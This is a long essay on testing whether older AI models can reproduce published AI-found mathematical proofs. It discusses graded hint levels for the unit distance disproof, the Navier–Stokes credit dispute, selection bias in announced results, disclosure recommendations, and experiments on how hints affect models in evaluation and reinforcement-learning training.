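They then trained the models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems that contained no zeros, except as the last digit of answers such as 10, and tested them on problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. No model succeeded, with or without language training. The models had no such trouble when the researchers held out other digits in the same way. They improved substantially when given tens or hundreds of examples containing zero, and those with language training needed about half as many examples.

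Like a hint level, the number of examples distinguishes between models that all fail unaided. But the filter was incomplete. It turned digits into words, so the models may well have read English sentences about zero, which could explain part of the advantage from language training. Zeng and colleagues needed only two graphics processors and about 48 hours per model, but the method is impractical for the systems that prove research theorems. Nobody will retrain a frontier model without algebraic number theory to see whether it rediscovers class field towers, and a model without that background couldn't prove much anyway.

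### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The best-known dispute about where an AI proof came from concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had resolved several closely related problems with help from various AI models, including OpenAI's.

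OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved. This and the performance of a model in training since 28 August encouraged them to set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two to prove that flows stay smooth and two to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution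 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge was wrong. They had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, not Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. The rumour still worked as an existence hint for the researchers, who decided to try these problems at that moment and to spend heavily on them. OpenAI does not report passing it on to the agents. The company might have tried the Millennium problems anyway, given how well the new model was doing, so it is impossible to estimate how much the hint helped. But a record of the help behind this proof should include the rumour, along with the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes once the Euler problem had been solved.

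Buckmaster raised a more serious possibility, because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. According to an account quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no reply. OpenAI eventually agreed that its first prompt came after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Buckmaster also saw the use of an outside force as a warning sign, because hardly anyone else was approaching the problem that way. He stressed that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and was not accusing anyone.

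OpenAI denied all allegations, Scientific American reports. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is for a fluid without an outside force. It explains its work on the forced version of Navier–Stokes by saying that it gave the agents every version of the problem.

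The proofs could also be similar because both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in earlier papers, where a model could have learned it. This weakens Buckmaster's warning sign considerably. It also weakens OpenAI's argument from the differences between the proofs, because a model could have learned from drafts that the strategy was promising, even if they didn't contain the proof it eventually found. The dates don't settle the matter either, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result by 15 August, about two weeks before training began. Settling it would require a search of OpenAI's training data, which outsiders can't carry out.

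This makes Navier–Stokes a bad choice for a tester, even apart from its cost. The same doubt would apply to any OpenAI model trained on user data from that period. Switching to another company's model may not remove it, since the pair used several companies' systems. A model completed before they began their drafts would be safe, but it might be too weak to reproduce anything unless given most of the proof.

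### Why published successes are a biased sample

OpenAI's October release covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it posed to its model, or about 9%. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI considers fully solved lowers the rate to about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. Such figures depend mainly on which problems the company counts. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a more systematic run, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues tried an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements then in one Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%.

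Many announcements include no such figure. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems and said that the tokens needed to find them would cost about $2,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduces this statement. Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success but didn't say how many. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. That is hearsay, but nothing OpenAI published at the time contradicts it.

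Drawing test problems from successes like these distorts the comparison in two ways, and the first makes the older model look worse than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model gets one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, with a 5% chance of solving each. It solves about 50, and the company publishes them. A tester then gives an older model one attempt at each of those 50. If the older model is exactly as good, it will solve two or three, and it will seem to have almost none of the new model's ability. Testers can correct for this by running the source model again on the same problems and comparing the two sets of fresh attempts. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have access to the source model.

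The second distortion works in the opposite direction. The problems that a model solves tend to suit AI, for example because the solution combines known methods that few people would think to put together. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta zeros theorem describes its own contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, though they count the unit distance problem among the exceptions. Older models learned from much the same literature by similar methods, so they probably share the newer model's strengths and will need less help on these problems than on others that mathematicians find equally hard. An older model can therefore be close to reproducing a published AI proof without being close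 to doing research mathematics in general.

Choosing problems at random removes this bias. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to filter out those that were not really open, which left 1,924. They picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. Conjectures it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which were also given the earlier failed attempts. The researchers gave no mathematical guidance. They removed web search after the first pass because the model had made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture and seemed to be reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem.

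The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, so they offered an answer to about 60% of the conjectures. The median cost was below two dollars per conjecture in each pass. When a fresh copy of the same model reviewed the answers, 84% passed, which implies a success rate of roughly 50%. The true rate could be well below that, because no expert checked the answers and wrong proofs by these models can be convincing.

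Many of the counterexamples were also unimpressive. The reviewing model classed about 60% of those that survived review from the first two passes as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. Some, such as a graph with a single point, exploited a carelessly worded conjecture that was presumably meant to exclude them. Counterexamples from the third pass typically involved less obvious constructions or longer arguments.

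The 60% success rate is much higher than OpenAI's 9%, even though the models were public. The most likely reason is that the problems were easier. A conjecture near the end of a recent preprint may never have been seriously attempted, while OpenAI posed what Leech and colleagues describe as major open problems. Random selection therefore makes a success rate interpretable, but only for the population of problems the researchers sampled.

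The study cannot rank the three models either, and Jenne and colleagues don't try to. The later models got only the conjectures that the earlier ones had failed to solve, along with the failed attempts. For assisted reproduction, a strong model would instead go first and attempt all 200 conjectures. Experts or Lean would check its answers, and every confirmed solution would become a test for the weaker models, which would start from the bare statement. The tester would have to discard solutions that exploit careless wording in a conjecture, since a weaker model could reproduce those without finding any mathematics. The report could then give the weaker models' distances and the share of conjectures that have no distance because the strong model failed too.

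### What companies should disclose

Testers who work with published results depend on what companies reveal about them. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study has set out what companies should disclose. Its nine members are mathematicians and physicists, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board, but it operates independently of AI companies and its members accept no payment for the work.

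AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. For each result that no person yet understands, the group asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and to explain how they came to use AI on that problem. For a large batch of results, companies should also report how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve. The group also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether.

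These details would give a tester much of the information they need. The prompt shows whether the source model had a direction hint, the time and cost set a fair budget for the test model, and the failures show how selective the sample is. An explanation of how the company came to the problem would reveal any rumour like the one behind the Navier–Stokes effort. The list omits how an earlier model did on the same problem, which a company could find out more easily than anyone else.

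OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release, which came out a week after the recommendations. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the group stressed its advisory role was not an endorsement of the results. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted and an average computing cost, but it published prompts for only ten results. Anyone who wants to reproduce one of the other 362 has to guess the prompt.

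## Writing hints of graded strength

After choosing a suitable result and a test model that cannot have seen its proof, the tester writes the hints. Each hint does part of the model's search for the proof, so the tester first has to divide that search into parts. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers tried to do this for the unit distance proof. His group at Cambridge studies what makes a mathematical problem difficult, and informally describes difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof.

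Gowers suggests a score something like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof with them. He doesn't use length alone because an expert who lacks a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints. He measures length using an imaginary "hint book" in which frequently useful advice has a short code. He had human experts in mind, but the same trade-off applies to models, which can make up for a missing hint with more computation.

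### Five kinds of hint

An existence hint changes only how long it makes sense to keep looking, without ruling out any argument. That can matter a great deal to people. Scientific American says that even the few experts who looked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture were unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some sign that it would succeed. Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Her imaginary group also has more than an existence hint, since its members know they want a counterexample, and choosing number theorists for the group hints at which tools to use.

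A direction hint removes all the work on the wrong side of the question. Its value depends on what the model expected. A model that considers both answers equally likely gains one bit, while a model that gives the conjecture only a 1-in-32 chance of being false gains five bits from learning that it is false. Erdős's conjecture had serious support, which Morrison attributes partly to the proof of a comparable bound for typical norms, which are other ways of measuring distance. A model that had learned this literature might well also expect the conjecture to be true.

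The direction, proof or disproof, also affects what kind of search could work. When Gowers first heard about OpenAI's result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until it got lucky.

A hint about the field or tool saves the model from searching the rest of mathematics. Current models have usually read about the relevant field already, so the hint gives them the idea of using it here. Naming the key construction or lemma removes most of the invention, but the model still has to choose the parameters and show that the construction works. An outline of the proof also provides the plan, leaving the model to fill in the estimates and check that the steps fit together. A model that succeeds only with an outline can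 carry out the argument but has given no evidence that it could find it. If it fails even with the outline, better ideas alone would not have been enough.

These kinds of hint can overlap. For instance, telling a model to prove that a problem has no fast algorithm gives the direction and largely determines the method, because nearly all such proofs translate a known hard problem into the new one.

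### Six levels for the unit distance proof

The series of hints below is an invented, roughly worded example of how a tester might apply this to the unit distance problem. Each level includes everything above it.

| Level | What the tester adds | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The conjecture that n points have at most n^(1 + o(1)) unit-distance pairs, with the instruction to prove or disprove it | |
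| 1 | Someone has settled this question. | Decide whether a long search is worthwhile |
| 2 | The conjecture is false. | Try to prove it |
| 3 | Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers. Replace them with the integers of other number fields. | Find the relevant area of mathematics |
| 4 | Use an infinite tower of fields whose discriminants stay below r^d, where d is the degree of the field and r is fixed. | Realise that the degree should grow, and find out which fields allow it |
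| 5 | Choose a tower in which one prime splits completely, and add i to each field. Apply the pigeonhole principle to ideal classes to get many numbers of absolute value 1. Count the pairs in a bounded window and project them onto the plane. | Plan the argument |

Even at level 0, a model may infer from the question itself that someone might already have a proof, which would give it an existence hint before level 1. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%. On reflection, Claude identified its biggest mistake as not treating the question as evidence that a proof might already exist. To prevent this inference, the tester can mix the problem with others that are still open and present them all in the same way.

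A level 1 hint must leave out extra details, because even small ones can help the model. "An AI settled this in May" suggests that the solution combines known methods. "There is a proof of a few pages" helps even more, because it implies that the model doesn't need to develop a large new theory.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is large, and Gowers's own second hint falls between them: "Take the best known construction and generalize it." He thinks this would be enough for a mathematician to make significant progress, because the grid points can naturally be viewed as Gaussian integers, and an algebraic structure suggests ways to generalise. The source model made the same move when it wrote in its reasoning that "Number fields deserve a closer look." A tester who wants finer distinctions could use Gowers's hint as an extra level, since a model that succeeds with it has found the number fields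 by itself.

Level 3 might help less than it seems to. Tsimerman had roughly this information when he searched unsuccessfully using fields of bounded degree, although he worked on the problem only briefly. A test model could get stuck in the same place. If so, most of the difficulty lies between levels 3 and 4, and the tester should add a level there.

When Gowers asked what would have helped, Sawin gave a suitable hint: "Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree", while working with prime ideals of bounded norm (in effect, keeping the primes small). The model would still have to discover that suitable towers exist. Sawin expected the hint to allow substantial progress but probably not to reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Tsimerman lists some of the remaining choices, such as the size of the primes, the size of the window and how much splitting to require. Requiring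 more splitting gives more unit distances but makes the fields harder to construct.

For the source model, levels 4 and 5 may have been close together. Shankar reports that it went through a vast range of ideas quickly but worked methodically once it had the crucial one. A weaker model could easily get stuck on the parameters even after getting the crucial idea, so there is good reason to keep both levels.

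The outline in level 5 also depends on which version of the proof the tester uses. OpenAI's model used many different primes, each only once, so it had to control how all of them split in the tower. After reading its proof, Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues describe the model's argument as "unnecessarily subtle" in this respect. The level 5 hint above follows Sawin's version, so a test model given this hint has an easier proof to write than the source model had. The tester should say which version the hints come from, and can use the original to compare the two models on the same task.

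### Xiao Ma's prompts and the hint in a choice

Ma told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that a disproof was known, which put the attempt at level 2. Ma also asked the model to expand on one of its own ideas. This raised the attempt to level 3 if Ma chose that idea after recognising it as the right one, but not if the choice was arbitrary.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model lists five ideas and only one, number fields, leads to a proof, which the model completes in 60% of attempts once it pursues that idea. If a person picks an idea at random, the success rate is 12%. A person who has read OpenAI's proof will pick number fields every time, which raises the rate to 60%. Choosing correctly among five equally plausible ideas supplies about 2.3 bits, more than a direction hint gives to a model with no prior opinion. A transcript in which the person picks number fields would look the same whether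 they guessed or had read the proof, so nobody can tell from the transcript alone how much help the model had.

A person who knows the proof can also help the model, perhaps without noticing, by asking it to recheck a step only when that step is wrong or by ending conversations that have gone off course. A tester can avoid this by writing every reply in advance and leaving the choice of ideas to the model or to a random draw. If the test needs a person in the conversation, that person should not have seen the proof.

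### Three records of guidance

The same scale can describe what people contribute when they steer models on open problems, even though they don't know the answer.

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reports that the model produced PhD-level research while Gowers's "mathematical input was zero". The problems came from a paper by Mel Nathanson and concern how many different sums one can form by adding h numbers from a set of k whole numbers, with repetition allowed. The question is how large the numbers must be for sets of size k to achieve every possible count. For h = 2, Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough and asked whether smaller ones would suffice. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the numbers grow only like k², which is the best possible rate. It mainly replaced one component of Nathanson's construction, in effect the powers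 of 2, with a more compact set that has the same useful property. Gowers supplied only the question, so this was an unaided attempt, or level 0.

The model had more help with the more impressive result, which concerned larger h. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already proved an exponential bound, and Gowers asked the model to tighten Rajagopal's argument. That corresponds to level 3, because Gowers had specified which method to improve. The model's first attempt gave a smaller bound, but still one of exponential type. Gowers then gave it a direction by asking it to aim for a polynomial bound.

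Rajagopal describes a further hint in his contribution to the same post. His construction used geometric series, whose terms grow exponentially. He asked the model, through Gowers, whether there were sets with similar sumset sizes but numbers of only polynomial size. In asking this, he stated the lemma that the proof needs, so the hint comes close to level 4. But he had no idea whether such sets existed or how to start building them, and the model produced the construction, which he calls "completely original". In his own list of steps, Gowers mentions only the request for a polynomial bound, so it is unclear how much of Rajagopal's question reached the model.

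Gowers's statement about his own input can therefore be accurate even though the model received mathematical guidance. The headline of The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* obscures this distinction by adding "with zero human help", although the article mentions that the model had Rajagopal's paper. A tester who relied on the headline would give an older model only the problem and overestimate the gap between the two models.

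The second record comes from theoretical computer science. Vincent Conitzer had been offering other researchers an open problem since 2015, about how hard it is to compute the best mechanism of a certain type (a mechanism is a set of rules for making group decisions). Conitzer's *More on AI and math* (2026) describes how he gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which made good partial progress but didn't solve it. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then got a solution from the same model on the first try, after it worked for nearly an hour. Conitzer's *Even more on AI and math* (2026) explains that O'Donnell had suggested the model first try to prove NP-hardness, which would mean that the problem almost certainly has no fast algorithm.

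O'Donnell's suggestion of NP-hardness is a level 2 hint that also points to a method. He didn't know the answer. He suggested NP-hardness because he thought the model was probably better at such proofs, and Conitzer regarded it as one of the two likely outcomes. Conitzer had thought it would be a nice story if the AI discovered an algorithm. If his prompt showed this hope, it may have pushed the model the wrong way.

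The two attempts differed in more than the suggestion, so comparing them doesn't show whether it helped. The model couldn't open Conitzer's PDF and at first spent a lot of time on a different problem that it had guessed. Conitzer credits O'Donnell's better prompting skills, and chance may also have played a part. Twenty attempts with the suggestion and twenty without, on a model the public could use, would have been a much better test.

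Conitzer found the AI's proof, which is more than seven pages long, so hard to follow that he decided to prove the result himself. His proof takes two pages and establishes a slightly stronger result. He says it helped to know which way the problem would resolve, but he is unsure whether trying to read the AI's proof gave him any more detailed intuition. He had more help than level 5 provides, since he had a complete proof, but he may have used little beyond knowing which way the problem would resolve. Hint levels describe the help a solver received, which can be much more than the help the solver used.

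Alpöge's account of the Riemann hypothesis describes the strongest guidance of the three. According to the remarks Mowshowitz quotes, the two ideas Alpöge wanted to combine come from a simplified "toy" setting, and the steering consisted of finding the corresponding situation for the real problem. The proof derives from Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly how many times a function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X.

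Alpöge chose the ideas and the setting, which puts the help at level 3 and partly at level 4. Claude contributed the length of the chain, but it is unclear from Alpöge's phrase "led us" who first thought of chaining theta lifts. Over the six weeks from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, Alpöge must have made many smaller choices about what to pursue. Each could have been a hint of the kind described above, but readers can't reconstruct them from a short summary.

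O'Donnell, Rajagopal and Alpöge were guessing, so their suggestions could have been wrong. A tester can still copy them exactly into a prompt for an older model, which receives the same words whether or not they were guesses. But the records probably make guidance in general look more reliable than it is, because people are much more likely to write about a suggestion that worked than about ten that failed.

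### Who should write the hints

The hints should be written by an expert in the right field. Gowers, who works mostly in combinatorics, could write the first two hints for the unit distance proof but had to ask Sawin for the third. Experts who have read the proof may also misjudge which steps were difficult because, as Tsimerman warns, it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

The source model's reasoning is a useful check on such judgements. If the model abandoned dozens of constructions before trying fields of growing degree, that step deserves its own level. The source model could also write the hints itself, which would be cheap and would let testers cover many results. But its phrasing might suit models from the same company, which have probably learned from similar data, and make a competitor's model seem further from reproducing the result. The company would also be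 writing the test used to measure its own progress.

A third model is more impartial and can apply the same instructions to a hundred proofs. But it may leave in a harmless-looking phrase that gives away the central idea. For a single important result, it is probably best for an expert to write the hints from the source model's reasoning and for a third model to check them for leaks. For a large batch, models would have to write the hints, and experts could check a random sample. Testers can avoid writing hints by revealing the first part of a written solution, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with competition problems. This works poorly for research papers, because their introductions often state the main idea.

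### Checking the order

Each level includes all the earlier hints, so no level contains less information than the one before, but a level may still add nothing. To check this, the tester can give a separate model the hints up to level 3 and ask it to guess the next one. This model, like the model being tested, must not have seen the proof. If it names towers with controlled discriminants in most of its attempts, level 4 adds little. If it can already do so with the hints up to level 2, their wording has probably leaked the idea.

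The other check is to run a reference model at every level and see whether its success rate rises with each added hint. A fall from nine successes in twenty to seven could easily be chance. A fall from fifteen to three would mean that the new hint is misleading, as level 3 could be if it leads the model to try fields of fixed degree. Such a hint is true and informative but makes the proof harder to find, so the tester should rewrite it or add Sawin's advice about increasing the degree.

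Longer prompts may also change how a model behaves, whatever they contain. A control prompt of the same length as the hint, filled with true but irrelevant facts about the unit distance problem, can show whether an improvement comes from the hint's mathematics.

### When the model is close to a different proof

The most serious weakness of a fixed series is that its later levels all lead to one proof. Suppose the tester uses Erdős's original, strict version of the conjecture. A model working unaided might be close to Alpöge's one-page disproof, which adjoins the square roots of more and more primes instead of building an infinite tower. The Lean version of this disproof relies on explicit bounds for those fields and two uses of the pigeonhole principle. Levels 1 to 3 would help this model. At level 4, the tester tells it to use a tower whose discriminants stay under control, a condition Alpöge's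 fields don't meet. A model that followed this hint would drop a nearly complete argument and start on one that needs more advanced theory. It might then fail until level 5 and appear much further from a solution than it was.

The example changes if the tester uses the loose version of the conjecture, as in the table. Alpöge's argument doesn't disprove that version, so a model close to finding the argument would still have substantial work to do, and the level 4 hint would be useful advice. How unfair a hint is therefore depends on the exact statement the model has to settle.

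This difficulty is likely to be common because AI models often find unexpected routes. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says everyone who had worked on the problem began with much the same sequence of moves. The language model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. If people had solved the problem first by extending their usual moves, hints from their proof would have steered the model away from its own solution.

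Existence and direction hints avoid this difficulty because they are compatible with every correct proof. From level 3 onwards, the tester can write a separate series of hints for each known proof, run the model on all of them, and use the series on which it needs the least help. This multiplies the work and still misses proofs that nobody has found. An easier precaution is to present the later hints as one possible approach and tell the model that it may continue with its own. The tester should also read the failed attempts at level 2 before moving on. If several of them pursue the same promising argument, and it isn't the source model's, a low score at level 4 is weak evidence of how close the model was to a proof.

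## How much hints help in controlled experiments

A controlled experiment gives the same model the same problems with and without a hint, so the difference in scores measures how much the hint helped. Existing experiments mostly use small models and problems from schools, contests or textbooks, so their effect sizes can't be carried over to research proofs, where hints might help far more or far less. The experiments are more useful for showing which models can use hints at all, and why a true hint sometimes makes a model do worse.

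### Small models on contest problems

*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It tested four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of competition-style problems. GPT-5.2 used each problem's reference solution to write a series of hints, and people checked that the hints were correct and didn't give away the answer. Each model received the hints one at a time and wrote part of the solution after each. GPT-5.2 and human reviewers marked the results.

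The table shows the scores of one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also shows the model's score when its most common answer from eight unaided attempts counted as its final answer.

| Problem set | Problems | Hints per problem (average) | No hints | Vote of eight attempts | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 75 | 8 | 44% | 48% | 69% |
| MATH-500 | 74 | 10 | 65% | 70% | 82% |
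| AIME 2024 | 29 | 12 | 21% | 21% | 69% |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 14 | 13% | 13% | 20% |

The hints raised the number of solved problems on AIME 2024 from 6 to 20, while the vote added nothing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, went from 0 to 13. But twelve hints on a school contest problem amount to an outline of the whole solution, so these gains are weak evidence about whether the models were close to finding a solution.

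The hints for AIME 2025 were much less useful. In eight runs with a fifth model, hints raised the average score on AIME 2024 from 18% to 47%, but the average on AIME 2025 was 9% without hints and 8% with them. The AIME 2025 problems may have been too hard for the model. The hints may also have been worse, because GPT-5.2 wrote them using only the final answers, not full solutions.

The gains from good hints probably come from their content rather than from working in short steps. When a small model without special training wrote the hints, the procedure stayed the same, but the number of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved fell from 35 to 27 on NuminaMath and from 56 to 40 on MATH-500.

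In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) varied how much of the solution the hint contained. They collected 151 exam problems that each define a new concept and then ask three linked questions. One problem is about sequences of points on an 8-by-8 grid in which each move goes 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other. The first question asks where a sequence starting at (3, 3) can go next, and the last asks for a proof that no sequence visits every point.

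Eight models attempted the last question with solutions to the earlier ones as hints. A correct solution to the first question raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average, and a correct solution to the second, which is closer to the final proof, raised it by 8 points. Solutions to both helped more than a solution to either alone, even when another model had written them and some were wrong. Correct solutions to both helped most. These models therefore succeeded more often with more help, which is the assumption behind using a series of hint levels.

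### Models that write Lean

The assumption fails for some models that specialise in formal proof. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, nearly all with a statement in Lean. Most also have a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea would be most useful. For example, the correct choice for a problem about the expected time a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries is the optional stopping theorem. In the hint experiment, the model saw this question and its correct answer before writing the proof. This is a hint about the tool, like level 3 in the unit distance example.

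The hints helped two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, prove more theorems, but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, an open model trained to write Lean proofs. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of Goedel-Prover each proved about 11% of the theorems, counting a theorem as proved if Lean accepted any of 16 attempts (for DeepSeek-R1) or 32 (for the Goedel-Provers). Testing these three models only with hints would show a clear gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the Goedel-Provers, even though they scored about the same without hints.

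Yu and colleagues saw an earlier sign of this in 2025 with FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems ranging from school olympiads to undergraduate mathematics. When models reasoned step by step before writing the formal proof, giving them a solution in ordinary language as a guide lowered their success rate. Yu and colleagues suggested that informal human reasoning adds noise in this setting. A full solution contains more information than any hint, so a shortage of information can't explain the result.

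*Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that hints did less harm to a newer Goedel-Prover with 32 billion parameters. The 645 tasks came from 27 projects that translate research mathematics into Lean. Each task provided the start of a project file and a passage from the paper being translated, and the model had to write the next definition, theorem statement or proof. The hint was one or more of 17 labels for how the project's Lean differed from the paper, such as "hypothesis change" or "proof strategy change".

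With the correct labels, the share of Goedel-Prover's definitions that Lean accepted fell from 57% to 48%, and its share of completed proofs fell from 24% to 21%. Other models' results changed by a few points in either direction. With so many models and measures, a few of these changes would probably look significant by chance, so the study alone is weak evidence of harm. But it agrees with the MathAdv result, which came from an experiment with different hints and a different version of the prover.

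This study's tasks are closer to research than the other studies' tasks, but its hints are less like those a tester would write. A label such as "proof strategy change" indicates that the Lean proof will differ from the paper's but doesn't give the model any idea for the proof.

### Why a true hint can fail

One explanation is that Goedel-Prover, which learned mostly from formal statements and proofs, has rarely seen advice in English. Its multiple-choice scores fit this explanation. The two versions that Yuan and colleagues tested picked the right theorem about 20% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among five options, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75%. A model that can't pick the right theorem when asked in English may also be unable to use it as advice.

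Khaitan and colleagues trained one model to predict their difference labels from passages of the papers. Only this model clearly benefited from the correct labels. Lean accepted 9 more of its definitions per hundred when it had them. They attribute the benefit to the model's familiarity with the format.

The paper suggests that the extra prose may distract Goedel-Prover. If so, the hint's content should hardly matter, and one version of the experiment gives some support for this. Its labels came from the trained predictor, which was no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. These labels lowered Goedel-Prover's proof score by 3.6 points, the same as the correct labels did. But an unfamiliar format would explain this equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could write the same hint as a Lean statement, which should help if the format was the problem, and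 compare it with an equally long but irrelevant piece of Lean.

A model may also understand the hint but be unable to carry out the step it names. GPT-5.4 picked the right theorem for 83% of the MathAdv questions but proved only 11% of the theorems in Lean. Many failed proofs in that study began with a reasonable idea but failed because the model invented a library result, left out a case or chose a command that couldn't prove the claim. Telling such a model which theorem to use mostly repeats what it already knows. Lean's error messages address the mistakes it makes in writing the proof, and when Yuan and colleagues let GPT-5.4 read them and try again, its score rose from 9% to 14%.

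A model's inability to use a hint explains why the hint makes no difference, but not why it lowers the score. The score drops only if the hint draws the model away from an approach that would have worked. For example, a prover that would have found a short proof by trying standard commands may instead attempt the theorem named in the hint and get stuck. Testers can look for this by reading the model's attempts at problems it solved without the hint but failed with it.

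Finally, some models ignore hints. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) inserted hints in the middle of a model's written reasoning. In early runs, the model often stopped reasoning at once, or began its next paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But" and returned to its own approach. To prevent this, they rewrote the hints in the model's style and blocked such words for the next 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words).

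Even then, the model failed on 370 of 2,500 contest problems, where it ignored or contradicted every hint. The strongest hints carried out the step it was stuck on. A failure at the highest hint level may therefore mean that the model never used the help. Testers can check this with little effort by reading some failed attempts, and by first giving the model hints on easier theorems to see whether it uses them.

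### How hints are used in training

In the experiments above, the model has the hint when it is tested. Other researchers give hints only during training and test the model without them.

The usual way to train models on mathematics is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In the version these researchers use, each attempt receives a reward R of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight in training is (R − m)/s, where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem.

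If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and all the weights are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For a model with success rate p, the chance of a group with both outcomes is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, this chance is about 0.8%, so the problem is almost always wasted. With a success rate of 50%, the chance is over 99%. The ideal hint for training therefore lets the model succeed in half of its attempts, which is also how the hint threshold is defined.

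*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. The model first attempts a problem without help. If every attempt fails, a copy of the model reads the reference solution and writes a weak hint, and the model tries again. If it still fails, it gets a medium hint and then, if needed, a detailed one. Training uses the first group of attempts that contains a success. The copy is updated during training so that its hints match the model's current ability.

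One of their examples is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The weak hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b and turn the condition into one about a simple expression. The medium hint adds that if b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which b cancels. The detailed hint gives the combination, (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7), which equals −56. Since b + 7 must then divide 56, the model only has to list the divisors of 56, which give b = 21 and b = 49, and add these two values to get 70.

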